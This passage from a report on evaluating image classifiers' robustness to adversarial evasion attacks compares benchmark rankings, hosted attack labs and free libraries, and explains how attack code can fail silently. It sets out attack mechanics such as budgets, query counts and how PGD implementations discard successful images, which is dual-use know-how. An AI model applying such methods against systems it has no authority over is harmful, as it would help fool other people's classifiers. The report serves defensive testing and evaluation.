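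Those figures cover the whole range of budgets, including ones below the usual test budget. The researchers found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed above that budget. The ℓ2 result may also exaggerate the problem for RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking, because most of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks had been trained against other norms. Rankings depend on the budget, but there is little evidence that the leaders would fall behind under somewhat stronger ℓ∞ attacks.

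### The attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues search for the smallest change to an image that fools a classifier. They compare their own searches with an attack frontier, a robustness curve built from the smallest change that any attack in their pool found for each image. This curve is the closest available estimate of the worst case, though a new attack could lower it.

Suppose attack A flips three images with changes of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.08, and attack B needs 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08. The frontier is 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08. The researchers score an attack by how much of the area above the frontier's curve it recovers, up to the budget where the frontier reaches 0% accuracy. Here A and B each score 71%, but together they score 100%. This is why they combine attacks instead of looking for a single best one. (The score comes from an earlier project, AttackBench, that rated attacks one at a time.)

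Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the average score most per query. It stops at a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on the other 13. The table shows the number of those 13 models on which the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

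| Norm and comparison | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, whole curve | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ1, usual budget only | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2, whole curve | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ2, usual budget only | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞, whole curve | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ∞, usual budget only | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest for ℓ2. With 12,000 queries, robust accuracy under the combination was on average 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack, and on one ImageNet network it was 15.5% rather than 20.3%. For ℓ∞ at the usual budget, AutoAttack was on average 0.2 points stronger, although it never used more than about 6,700 queries per image on these models. This result therefore requires little correction to the ℓ∞ standings on RobustBench.

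The comparison of whole curves is less certain. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Many of the differences under ℓ∞ are only a few tenths of a point, small enough that estimating between the tested budgets could affect the comparison.

### One score for a whole curve

Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to rank defences without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest change that any model in the pool can withstand, as measured by their attacks. The resulting curve is the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. The table shows the DOI of five CIFAR-10 networks, including the leader for each norm.

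| Norm the network trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| ℓ1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| ℓ2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% |

The top network for each norm had been trained against that norm, and the ℓ∞ leader ranked in the bottom half for the other three. *Auto-ART* also reports that robustness varied by norm, with a worst-case gap averaging 23.5 points across ten leading CIFAR-10 models. Networks trained against several norms at once had more even results but ranked first for none. An attacker can choose the kind of change, so a high ℓ∞ rank is weak evidence that a model is safe against other kinds, such as large changes to a few pixels.

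The DOI can also change which models rank highest. The top-ranked ℓ∞ model has 66.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, compared with 67.8% for two other networks, but its DOI is about four points higher than theirs. However, because the DOI averages over budgets, it can hide important differences. P and Q in the example both have a DOI of 67%, yet Q is much better against small changes and P against large ones, so a tester who knows which budgets matter should read the curve.

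The index also depends on which models are in the pool. A more serious weakness is that every attack used to compute it relies on gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could get an undeservedly high score. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, as a safeguard against this.

### A benchmark rank and an organisation's own data

A high rank is good evidence that a training method works, because other researchers have had the chance to break it. But the score doesn't carry over to a new dataset. Using the same architecture and number of synthetic images, one method reaches 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget. Both datasets contain small colour photographs, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

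The ranking of methods may carry over to other datasets better. That method is fifth on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100, and several others are near the top of both lists. But the two datasets are so similar that this is a weak test, and medical scans or factory photographs could produce a different ranking. Few organisations also have tens of millions of suitable extra images to train on.

Resistance to attack also doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary disturbances. When Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, an ordinary network kept 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones kept between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, they note, but the weakness in fog would still matter to an organisation with outdoor cameras.

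An organisation that downloads a ranked model and retrains it on its own labels has a new model with no score. It can run AutoAttack on that model for free, ideally on at least 1,000 of its own images, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. A method from Scionis and colleagues saves time when comparing a new model with one already in use. The organisation attacks the new model with 4,000 queries per image and compares the resulting curve with the old model's curve at 12,000. If the new curve is already lower everywhere, the new model is weaker on those images and attacks, because more queries can only lower its curve further.

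## Free hosted labs and the tests they run

An organisation that can't write its own attack code can use a hosted lab, such as Mindgard's AI Security Labs. Mindgard, a security company that grew out of Lancaster University in 2022, launched the Labs on 7 February 2024 as a free online tool with more than 170 attack scenarios (Mindgard, 2024).

### From "free forever" to a 30-day trial

Mindgard originally promised that the Labs were "100% free forever". Each user could run up to five combinations of an attack, a dataset and a machine learning framework on Mindgard's computers, and a typical test took several minutes. In July 2025, Mindgard still invited readers to sign up for free in the *Introduction* to its documentation.

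The terms are now much narrower. Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement*, updated on 9 March 2026, normally limits free access to 30 days, allows it solely for deciding whether to buy, and lets Mindgard end it at any time. *Trial Limitations & PoC* adds that the trial lacks some features and recommends booking a demo to get them. By June 2026, Mindgard's *Introduction* no longer invited readers to sign up for free. A free test is probably still possible in late 2026, but only for a month and as part of a sales process.

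The trial may not cover image classifiers. Mindgard's May 2026 instructions for its command-line tool describe tests of language models only, and its September 2026 guide deals only with prompts. But *See Beyond the Prompt*, the company's home page in February 2026, still listed vision models as supported, and Mindgard's *Python SDK* still included an example image test in August. The company has clearly shifted its focus to other work. In November, Mindgard (2026) announced a feature that passes its findings to AI agents that fix vulnerabilities. Anyone who wants an image test should ask Mindgard before signing up. The runs below follow the instructions from 2024 and 2025, when the tool clearly supported image classifiers.

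### A run on a supplied model

The user installed the command-line tool, logged in and typed `mindgard sandbox cfp_faces` to start a test of a face model on Mindgard's servers. The name `cfp_faces` presumably refers to Celebrities in Frontal-Profile, a public collection of face photographs. The user didn't have to supply a model, images or labels. Mindgard explained in May 2024 that each test produced a risk score, and that the tool signalled a failure if any score was above a threshold.

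A run like this shows a newcomer how a test works and confirms that the software is installed correctly. The score measures only Mindgard's face model, so it gives no information about the user's own classifier. That model isn't a fair sample of face models either, because a company that sells security tests has good reason to pick one that the attacks work on.

The model supplied in the current version is a language model. Mindgard now offers a button that runs the full suite of attacks on it. A results page then shows the percentage of successful attempts, the inputs and outputs, and suggested fixes.

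### A run on the user's own classifier

Suppose an organisation has a classifier that checks bean leaves for disease. Following Mindgard's instructions, its staff would write a short settings file with a name for the model, its type ("image"), the endpoint's address, an access key and the name of a Mindgard dataset, in this case `beans`. They would also list the labels: 0 for angular leaf spot, 1 for bean rust and 2 for healthy.

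Mindgard asked for the label list because many classifiers don't return a score for every class. In its example, the endpoint receives a photograph and returns five labels, from "stretcher" at 0.44 to "neck brace" at 0.03. This partial list is enough for an untargeted Square Attack. While the classifier still ranks the correct label first, the attack tries to reduce the margin between the top two scores.

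When the user submits the test, the tool runs a preflight check to confirm that the model is online. Mindgard doesn't describe this as an accuracy check, so the user should make sure beforehand that the classifier handles the unaltered images well. The tool then runs Square Attack and Boundary Attack. According to Mindgard's January 2025 announcement, *AI Red Teaming for Image Models*, Square Attack sends more than 300 altered images and Boundary Attack sends more than 3,000.

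The user can limit how many requests the tool sends at once. If it sends five at a time and each is answered in half a second, it makes 10 requests a second. At that rate, the 3,000 requests for a Boundary Attack take five minutes. Mindgard doesn't say whether its figures are for a single image or a whole test. If they are for a single image, an attack on 100 images would take 300,000 requests and more than eight hours. The default ceiling in Mindgard's *CLI Reference* is now 3,600 requests a minute, six times the rate in this example, so an organisation whose endpoint also serves customers should probably test a separate copy.

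The test can also block the release of a new model. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, with zero meaning success. A release pipeline (the automated steps that check and publish a new version) normally stops at any other number. Under the original rule, Mindgard's tool returned a non-zero code if any attack had a risk score above the user's threshold. If two attacks scored 40 and 60, a threshold of 50 would stop the release because of the 60. A threshold of 100 would never stop a release, because no score could exceed it.

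Mindgard has since changed the rule, and its descriptions of the new one conflict. According to the May 2026 instructions, a test fails if the share of flagged events is at or above the threshold. The *CLI Reference* defines the threshold as the percentage of tests that must pass, but then says that results above it cause a failure. If the threshold is 80 and 30% of attacks succeed, the model fails under the requirement that 80% of tests pass, because only 70% did, but it passes if a result must exceed 80 to cause a failure. A team should try the setting on a model it knows is weak before relying on it to stop a release.

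### What scores of 80% and 100% mean

Mindgard demonstrated its image test on a vision transformer for MNIST digits, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mindgard rated Square Attack a high threat, with a risk score of 80%, and Boundary Attack a critical threat, with a risk score of 100%.

The announcement doesn't define the risk score. Mindgard's results pages now show the percentage of attempts "deemed successful", which is probably what the score meant in 2025 too. Even so, the announcement omits the perturbation budget, number of images and clean accuracy, any of which could change what the scores mean.

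The budget matters most for Square Attack. On the Minot State digit network, PGD's success rate was 4.8% at a budget of 0.05 and 93.9% at 0.20. Mindgard used a different network and attack, so we can't work out its budget from those figures. But they show that a score of 80% could come from a very fragile model under a small budget or an ordinary one under a large budget. Mindgard's general description of Square Attack doesn't give a budget either.

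The 100% success rate for Boundary Attack is even less informative. Mindgard notes that this attack starts from an image the model already mislabels. If any wrong label counts as a success, the attack will score 100% against nearly every classifier, including a very robust one. The useful result is how far the final image is from the original, and a success rate is meaningful only if the tester limits that distance.

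A run of 3,000 queries may leave that distance large. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, the Boundary Attack's median distance after 5,000 queries was still equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 8% of its range, compared with 0.6% for HopSkipJump. The Boundary Attack should get closer on MNIST digits, which have far fewer pixels, but Mindgard doesn't report how close it got.

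The number of images determines how precise the scores are. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate, assuming the tester picked the images at random.

| Images tested | True rate if 80% succeeded | True rate if 100% succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% to 99% | at least 48% |
| 10 | 44% to 97% | at least 69% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | at least 96% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | at least 99.6% |

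With only five images, the demonstration would show little more than that the attacks sometimes work. The current tool still limits sample size. It defaults to a "fast" mode, and users have to contact Mindgard to unlock the two modes that test more samples.

A user with access to the Python version could check whether the risk score counts ordinary errors as successful attacks. That version lets the user replace the model with a few lines of code, so one option is a dummy that labels every image 7. No perturbation can change its answer, and it mislabels about 90% of MNIST digits before any attack begins. A risk score near 90% would mean that the tool counts those errors, and a score near 0% would mean that it leaves them out.

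### Six datasets and everyone else's labels

Users of the command-line tool had to choose one of six public datasets.

| Dataset | Images | What the classifier has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| `mri` | MRI scans | Alzheimer's disease |
| `xray` | Chest X-rays | Pneumonia |
| `rvltest_mini` | Documents | Letters, memos and other types |
| `eurosat` | Satellite images | Ten kinds of terrain, such as forest or river |
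| `mnist` | Handwritten digits | 0 to 9 |
| `beans` | Bean leaves | Two diseases, or healthy |

A manufacturer whose classifier sorts screws into "good", "scratched" and "bent" can't use any of these. If the manufacturer chose `beans`, the classifier would label every leaf a good, scratched or bent screw. The attack would have no correct answer to change, so a high risk score wouldn't measure how vulnerable the classifier is on images of screws.

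Mindgard's *Get Started for Free*, an earlier comparison of its plans, listed dataset uploads, white-box tests and the full attack library as paid features, so free users could test their own models but couldn't upload suitable photographs. The Python version can connect to a model with an unusual interface, but it doesn't solve this problem, because its example still selects the images by dataset name.

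Even if the labels match, the images may differ from the user's own. A hospital could test its pneumonia classifier on `xray`, but its own machines may produce X-rays with different contrast or framing. The classifier's training data may also include the public images. Models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so the test could make the classifier look harder to fool than it is.

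The screw manufacturer could instead train a second network of the same design on the bean leaves and attack that. This would test the design and the training method, but not the classifier in the factory. The second network would be a poor substitute for that classifier, because two nearly identical digit networks, from Hummel and colleagues and from Inkawhich's tutorial, differed by almost 28 points under the same attack.

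The two free attacks also can't replace a white-box test. At ε = 0.05, 300 Square Attack queries per image would be enough to fool an ordinary network such as ResNet-50 on most photographs. A model with adversarial training usually takes more queries, and AutoAttack allows its version of Square Attack 5,000. A short test is therefore most likely to miss weaknesses in models that their owners have tried to defend.

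### Other hosted services

The security company Dreadnode offers a service closer to what the screw manufacturer needs. Dreadnode's *Evasion* describes attacks that start from any image that the user chooses and the model labels correctly. The user also states the number of classes. The service has no fixed list of datasets, so a photograph of a screw would work.

Besides HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and Square Attack, the service has two score-based attacks that work on images. SimBA changes one value at a time. ZOO estimates the gradient from queries, and Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming* says it can take thousands of them even for a 64-pixel image. Users can start an attack from Python or a command line, or describe it in plain English to an AI agent. In one example, the user asks the agent to find the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label of a real image of a 7.

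The report shows the original and altered images side by side, with the distance between them, the number of pixels changed and the number of queries. A graph shows how the distance fell as the attack used more queries. Dreadnode considers a model exposed if a tiny change flips the label after few queries. It considers the model to have resisted the attack if the change has to be large enough to visibly spoil the image, or if the attack needs more queries than the service allows. These criteria are a much better basis for a verdict than a success rate alone, although Dreadnode doesn't put a number on "tiny".

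An ℓ2 distance is also hard to interpret without the image's size and pixel range. In one of Dreadnode's examples, HopSkipJump flips a digit's label at a distance of 3.18, which the company describes as fooling the model "cheaply". The documentation mentions digits of 8 by 8 and 28 by 28 pixels but doesn't give this one's size or pixel range. If spread evenly over a 28-by-28 digit with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 3.18 changes each pixel by about 11% of the range. On an 8-by-8 digit with the same range, the change is 40%, which would be easy to see. If the 8-by-8 digit instead had values from 0 to 16, as in some small digit collections, the change would be only 2.5%.

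The example attacks also target single images. One success proves that a harmful change exists for that image, but measuring a success rate requires many images. At Dreadnode's example limit of 500 queries per image, a test of 100 images could take 50,000 queries.

Dreadnode's guides to these attacks don't state a price, so the service may not be free. Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Testing* explains how to test an animal classifier on a supplied dataset, but it refers interested readers to the company's trial representatives and doesn't describe an open free lab.

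Free public exercises are easier to find for people who can read some code. Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial, for example, runs in a web browser through Google Colab, which provides computing time and has a free tier. The tutorial covers only attacks on a digit classifier, but it states every budget and the number of images, which Mindgard's demonstration didn't. An organisation that wants to test on its own data can use AI Verify Foundation's *How to Prepare Image Datasets and Models*, which requires a folder of images, a table of correct labels and the model. This takes more preparation than picking a dataset from a menu, but the results are about the images the organisation cares about.

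### The case for free labs

Mindgard argued at the launch that organisations overlook security risks in AI because they lack skills, time and money. It said that specialist tests took months and that any change to the model or its data meant starting again. Users can rerun an automated test whenever the model changes. This is an advantage for image classifiers with suitable labels, because the user needs only a settings file and a few commands.

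But Mindgard overstated how little was available before. Its co-founder Peter Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster, said there had been "nowhere for technical teams to learn about the real threats to AI security". The CleverHans library had offered free attacks since 2016, and Inkawhich's tutorial dates from 2018. The Labs added a way to run attacks without programming. Williams (2024), in *Mindgard unveils tool to assess cyber risk in AI systems*, repeated the company's claims in much the same words a day after the launch, so the article isn't independent support for them.

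A free lab also seems likely to make people who would never read a research paper aware of evasion attacks, but Mindgard's launch announcement came too early to include evidence of what users learned or fixed. Awareness is useful only if it is accurate. A user who gets a score of 100% from a Boundary Attack might conclude that image classifiers are fragile, which is true of most undefended ones, but a robust model could produce the same score.

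### Vendor interest and false reassurance

Mindgard makes money by selling fuller versions of its free tests. It raised $30 million in August 2026 to expand its engineering, sales and marketing, according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. A company that sells fuller tests benefits when its free ones produce alarming scores, and a Boundary Attack without a distance limit would reliably produce them. There is no evidence that Mindgard chose its settings for this reason.

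Letting outsiders repeat the test is the usual way to answer this kind of suspicion. Both attacks are public, and anyone with the same model, images and settings could run them with free software, but Mindgard's demonstration leaves out the settings. Its services agreement also forbids customers from showing results to third parties without Mindgard's consent, unless the law requires disclosure or the third party is helping to fix the problem. Mindgard's *End User License Agreement*, which covers software that customers install themselves, bans benchmarking of the product and doesn't guarantee that results are accurate or complete. Such clauses are common in commercial software, but they make it hard for anyone else to check the scores.

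A low score could do more harm than an inflated one, because managers who see a pass every week may conclude that the classifier is safe, even though the test covered only two attacks on public images. An attacker might instead send a finished transfer attack or use a method designed for that model.

A basic test is useful when it finds something, because even one adversarial example within a sensible budget proves that the classifier has a weakness. A pass proves much less, but it can still be useful if the user knows the norm and budget, the number of images, the clean accuracy on them and the queries allowed per image. Dreadnode's reports already include the distance and query count, so hosted labs could make a pass much easier to interpret by reporting more.

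### Giving a lab access to a model

To test a private classifier, an organisation normally has to give the lab an endpoint address and an access key. Someone with that access could also carry out other attacks that Dreadnode lists, such as training a copy of the model on its answers, working out whether a certain record was in the training data, or reconstructing a typical image of each class. Dreadnode's example of copying a model allows 2,000 queries, fewer than one of Mindgard's Boundary Attack runs uses. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because thousands of near-copies of one image reveal less about a model than 2,000 varied images would.

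Mindgard's agreement allows the company to copy and process customers' data and systems as reasonably needed to provide and improve its services. Mindgard may also use the data for benchmarking after removing anything that identifies the customer. Dreadnode's command-line version gets sample records from the endpoint, including some from the training data, so an organisation that forgot to close that access afterwards would itself be leaking the data.

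Several precautions reduce these risks. The organisation can test a temporary copy of the model with a key that it cancels afterwards. In 2025, Mindgard let trial users run its tool inside their own network, so the endpoint didn't have to be open to the internet, though the company's servers presumably still received the model's answers. Dreadnode's Python attacks can return results to the user's machine without registering a finding on Dreadnode's platform. If the endpoint is already public, a lab can learn little more than any other customer could. The risks are greatest for a private model trained on sensitive images, such as medical scans.

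An organisation that rents its classifier from another company may also need that company's permission. Mindgard requires its customers to get all such permissions and to accept that a test may slow the system down or make it unavailable.

### Misuse by the lab's own users

A dishonest user could use a service that can attack any endpoint to attack someone else's system. Mindgard's agreement requires users to have lawful authority over the system they test, but according to its instructions, they need only an address and, where necessary, a key to set up a test. Someone with an ordinary customer account on an image-labelling service would have both.

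But the free version would have given such a user little help. Attack code was already free, and Mindgard required a login, which leaves a record. Its attacks also altered only images from fixed datasets of digits, leaves and X-rays, which are no use to someone trying to get a particular banned photograph past a filter.

Dreadnode's service returns an altered version of any image the user supplies, which is what that person would want. The screw manufacturer also needs this for a proper test, so banning users' own images would make a lab less useful as well as less dangerous. A better safeguard might be to ask users to prove that they control the endpoint, for example by placing a code from the lab on the same web domain. That would stop most attacks on other people's classifiers and still let organisations test with their own photographs.

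## Free libraries and test platforms, and audits of their attacks

An organisation that can write some Python doesn't need a hosted lab. On its own machines, it can test with its own photographs, use white-box attacks and keep the model private. It also has to choose the settings and judge whether the attack worked. This is difficult because audits of the free tools have found settings and coding faults that can make a defenceless model look almost invulnerable.

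### ART, HEART and Dioptra

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library with dozens of evasion attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. The user puts the model in a wrapper, a piece of code that gives all attacks a common interface to the model's predictions or gradients. ART has wrappers for PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn and several other frameworks. A black-box wrapper needs only a function that returns predictions, so ART can also attack a rented classifier through its endpoint.

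HEART is a smaller library that builds on ART. It offers a selection of ART's attacks to people who test models for the US Department of Defense, with step-by-step guides and a front end for users who write little code. According to IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, HEART also attaches metadata to each assessment and follows MAITE, a common set of rules for passing models and data between testing tools.

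NIST's *Dioptra* is a platform for organising and recording tests. Release 1.1.0 runs as a set of Docker images (ready-packaged programs) on an organisation's own server, and users control it through a web page or from Python. They describe an experiment in a short text file and assemble it from plugins, which can import existing Python packages such as ART. Dioptra saves a snapshot of everything the experiment used and keeps the full history of inputs, so another tester can repeat the run.

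A repeatable test can still be flawed, since a faulty attack will produce the same faulty result every time. Dioptra 1.1.0 has user logins, but NIST lists access controls as "coming soon", so teams that shouldn't see each other's models are probably better off with separate installations.

### Which tools are still maintained

Attack libraries depend on frameworks such as PyTorch, which change often, so a neglected library may eventually stop working. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) checked 28 free tools on 21 January 2026. They counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the previous 180 days. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and one had been formally archived by its owner. They estimate that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years of their first change.

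The table lists the tools most relevant to image classifiers. Counterfit is a command-line tool from Microsoft, and the others are Python libraries. The attack counts include attacks other than evasion.

| Tool | Attacks | Year of last change | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 74 | 2025 | Active |
| SecML-Torch | 5 | 2025 | Active |
| Counterfit | 82 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 55 | 2024 | Inactive |
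| CleverHans | 18 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Torchattacks | 34 | 2023 | Inactive |
| AutoAttack | 4 | 2023 | Inactive |

CleverHans has the most GitHub stars of any tool in the study, at 6,402, so popularity is a poor guide to maintenance. The three active tools missing from the table deal with malware or language models.

ART itself is less actively maintained than its status suggests. IBM gave it to a branch of the Linux Foundation in 2020, and 109 people have contributed to it. But OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, a page that tracks the code, showed in June 2026 that the code had last changed on 12 December 2025, 180 days earlier. Unless someone has changed it since, ART now fails the same test. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows that the newest release in June was still version 1.20.1, from July 2025, although people and automated systems were downloading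 ART almost 28,000 times a month.

The study didn't include HEART or Dioptra. In March 2025, Safety CLI's *heart-library* listed HEART 0.5.0, released on 30 January 2025, as the latest version. That listing is too old to show whether IBM still updates HEART. NIST says development of Dioptra is continuing.

An inactive tool can still be useful. AutoAttack's code hasn't changed since 2023, but researchers still used it as their standard of comparison in 2026, and unchanging code makes old results easier to repeat. The main drawback is that known faults may never get fixed. Fixes can be slow even in active projects. ART's developers have taken an average of 173 days to close a reported issue.

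### A local test, step by step

The screw manufacturer from the previous section could run a full test with ART. Its staff would first give the PyTorch wrapper the network, a loss function, the image size, the number of classes (three) and the range of valid pixel values. The range is easy to get wrong. If the photographs use values from 0 to 255 and the tester sets ε to 8/255, the attack can change each value by only 0.03 of a step. It would fail on almost every image, and the model would look robust. If the network expects colours on another scale, the wrapper should convert them, so that ε still refers to the original pixels.

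The staff would then choose the images, preferably at least 1,000 that the network didn't see in training, and run them through the network without any attack. Suppose the network labels 960 of 1,000 correctly, a clean accuracy of 96%. The staff need to attack only those 960, because the other 40 are already wrong.

Next they would run a weak attack, such as FGSM, and a strong one, such as PGD with 100 steps and several random starts. Suitable budgets would be 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, plus one large enough to let the attack set every pixel to any value. If 240 of the 960 images are still classified correctly after PGD at 4/255, robust accuracy is at most 24% and the attack success rate is 75%.

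Plotting accuracy against budget for both attacks reveals some mistakes. Both curves should start at 96%. The PGD curve should lie on or below the FGSM curve and fall steadily to zero. If it levels off at 30% or rises above the FGSM curve, that suggests the PGD attack has stalled.

The staff should save everything needed to repeat the test, including the exact model file, the list of images, the library's version, the norm and budgets, and the attack's loss, step size, number of steps, restarts and random seed. Dioptra can store most of this automatically.

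### What a worked example leaves open

HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack* gives a much shorter version of such a test, which takes less than two minutes. Its example model sorts aerial photographs into six classes, such as buildings and oil tankers. The guide attacks five photographs with ten versions of PGD at ε = 0.1, and reports a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

With only five photographs, the model's true robust accuracy against these attacks could be as high as 52%. The budget of 0.1 is more than six times the usual one for photographs of this size. In the log, the best attack on one photograph took ten steps of 0.001, which can't change any pixel value by more than 0.01, or about 2.6/255. A small budget is therefore enough to change the model's label for at least one photograph, which the score at 0.1 doesn't show.

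The name "AutoAttack" could also mislead readers. ART's function of that name runs whatever attacks the user supplies, here ten versions of PGD, so the result isn't comparable with a RobustBench score. The function's default version probably isn't the standard test either, because ART's list of attacks doesn't include FAB, one of the four standard attacks.

### How AttackBench measures an attack

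Suppose the smallest changes that make a model mislabel two photographs are 0.02 and 0.04. A strong attack finds both. A weak attack finds a change of 0.03 for the first photograph and none for the second. With changes limited to 0.025, the model's measured robust accuracy is 50% under the strong attack and 100% under the weak one.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measured how far each attack falls short of the best available result. That result is the combined curve of all the attacks tested, the same idea as the attack frontier described earlier. An attack's optimality on one model is

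ξ = (ρε₀ − *A*) / (ρε₀ − *A*\*)

where ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. *A* is the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and *A*\* is the area under the combined curve.

In the example, ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 0.04. The combined curve stays at 100% until 0.02, then at 50% until 0.04, so *A*\* is 0.03. The weak attack's curve stays at 100% until 0.03, then at 50% until 0.04, so *A* is 0.035. The attack's optimality is 0.005/0.010, or 50%. An attack that never succeeds scores 0%, and one that finds the smallest known change for every image scores 100%. An attack's overall score is its average across models.

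Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six libraries and the original researchers' code. They tested all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models, then dropped some that did poorly and tested 35 on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and the attacks mostly ran with their default settings.

Some attacks scored poorly in every library. FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, with similar results across the five libraries that include it. It is weak because it takes a single step, not because the libraries implement it badly. The highest-ranked attacks all adjusted their step size as they ran.

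### The same attack with different results

APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack, showed much larger differences between libraries. AdvLib is another free library of attacks.

| Dataset and norm | Stronger version of APGD | Weaker version of APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Original code and AdvLib, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
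| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues traced ART's 26% to a default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the original code and AdvLib start from one. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the limited number of passes. APGD runs at a fixed budget, so AttackBench has to try up to ten budgets to find the smallest at which it succeeds. With five starts at each budget, ART's version could run out of passes before trying the small ones.

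The 26% score therefore doesn't show that ART's APGD is broken. A tester who runs it at a single budget and lets it finish should see a much smaller drop. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the drop from 90.9% to 26% without mentioning that it applies only to the ℓ1 norm, which makes ART look worse than it is. In the more widely used ℓ∞ norm, the gap is 20 points.

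On ImageNet, the original code was weaker than the AdvLib version. The researchers report that the two differ in their default loss, which was cross-entropy in the original and the DLR loss in AdvLib. So neither the original code nor a popular library is always the safer choice. A tester should set the loss and number of restarts explicitly and try both losses.

The *AttackBench* paper also reports five programming errors and describes three of them, all crashes, which a user would at least notice. The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes if any of its starting images is classified correctly. The DeepFool attack crashes in Torchattacks if a label equals the number of classes, and the ℓ0 version of the FMN attack crashes in Foolbox during its projection step.

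### Attacks that discard their successes

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found a less obvious fault in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used libraries: ART, Foolbox, CleverHans and Torchattacks. If a model mislabeled an image after step 12 of a 20-step attack, but later steps moved the image back to where the model labeled it correctly, the libraries returned the image from step 20. A tester would then count the model as having withstood the attack, even though an attacker would use the image from step 12.

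The fault mainly inflates the measured robustness of defences that disturb the gradient, against which PGD is already unreliable. The researchers found discarded successful attacks on 23% of images for a defence that makes the gradient change erratically, and on 33% for one that randomly transforms each image. They found none for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

AttackBench itself stores the best image from each run, so this fault doesn't reduce its scores. Someone who calls the same libraries directly may get weaker attacks than the ones AttackBench scored.

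### Whether anyone has fixed the faults

ART's published release notes contain no sign of a fix for either problem. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.1* lists a small fix to PGD, but it concerns moving data to the right processor. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists no fixes. That release removed support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, though ART's documentation still lists both as supported. In any case, users can change ART's setting of five restarts.

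The inactive libraries are less likely to improve. As of January 2026, Torchattacks had last changed in 2023, before Cinà and colleagues reported the DeepFool crash, so their report can't have led to a fix in the main code. Foolbox last changed in 2024, so there is a small chance that someone fixed its crash. CleverHans last changed in 2023, which left time to fix PGD, but in 2025 Cinà and colleagues still described returning the last image as common in existing libraries.

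A user can check whether a library discards successful attacks by running PGD without a random start for 10 steps, then again for 20 steps with the same step size. If the first run fools the model on an image and the second doesn't, the library is returning its last image instead of its best. Until someone fixes the code, the user can save the image after every step and count the attack as successful if any of them fools the model.

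### Signs of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned six common failures into checks that a program can run automatically.

| What goes wrong | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a substitute for the faulty step on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within a tiny distance of the image | Average the loss over many slightly altered copies |
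| The library discards a success | An earlier step fools the model but the last one doesn't | Keep the best image |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores the defence | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include the defence in the attack |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

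They then re-ran published tests of seven defences, using 100 images for each, and fixed the problems the checks found. With these fixes, accuracy under attack fell sharply for all seven defences.

| Defence | Original test | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations of the image | 32% | 0% |
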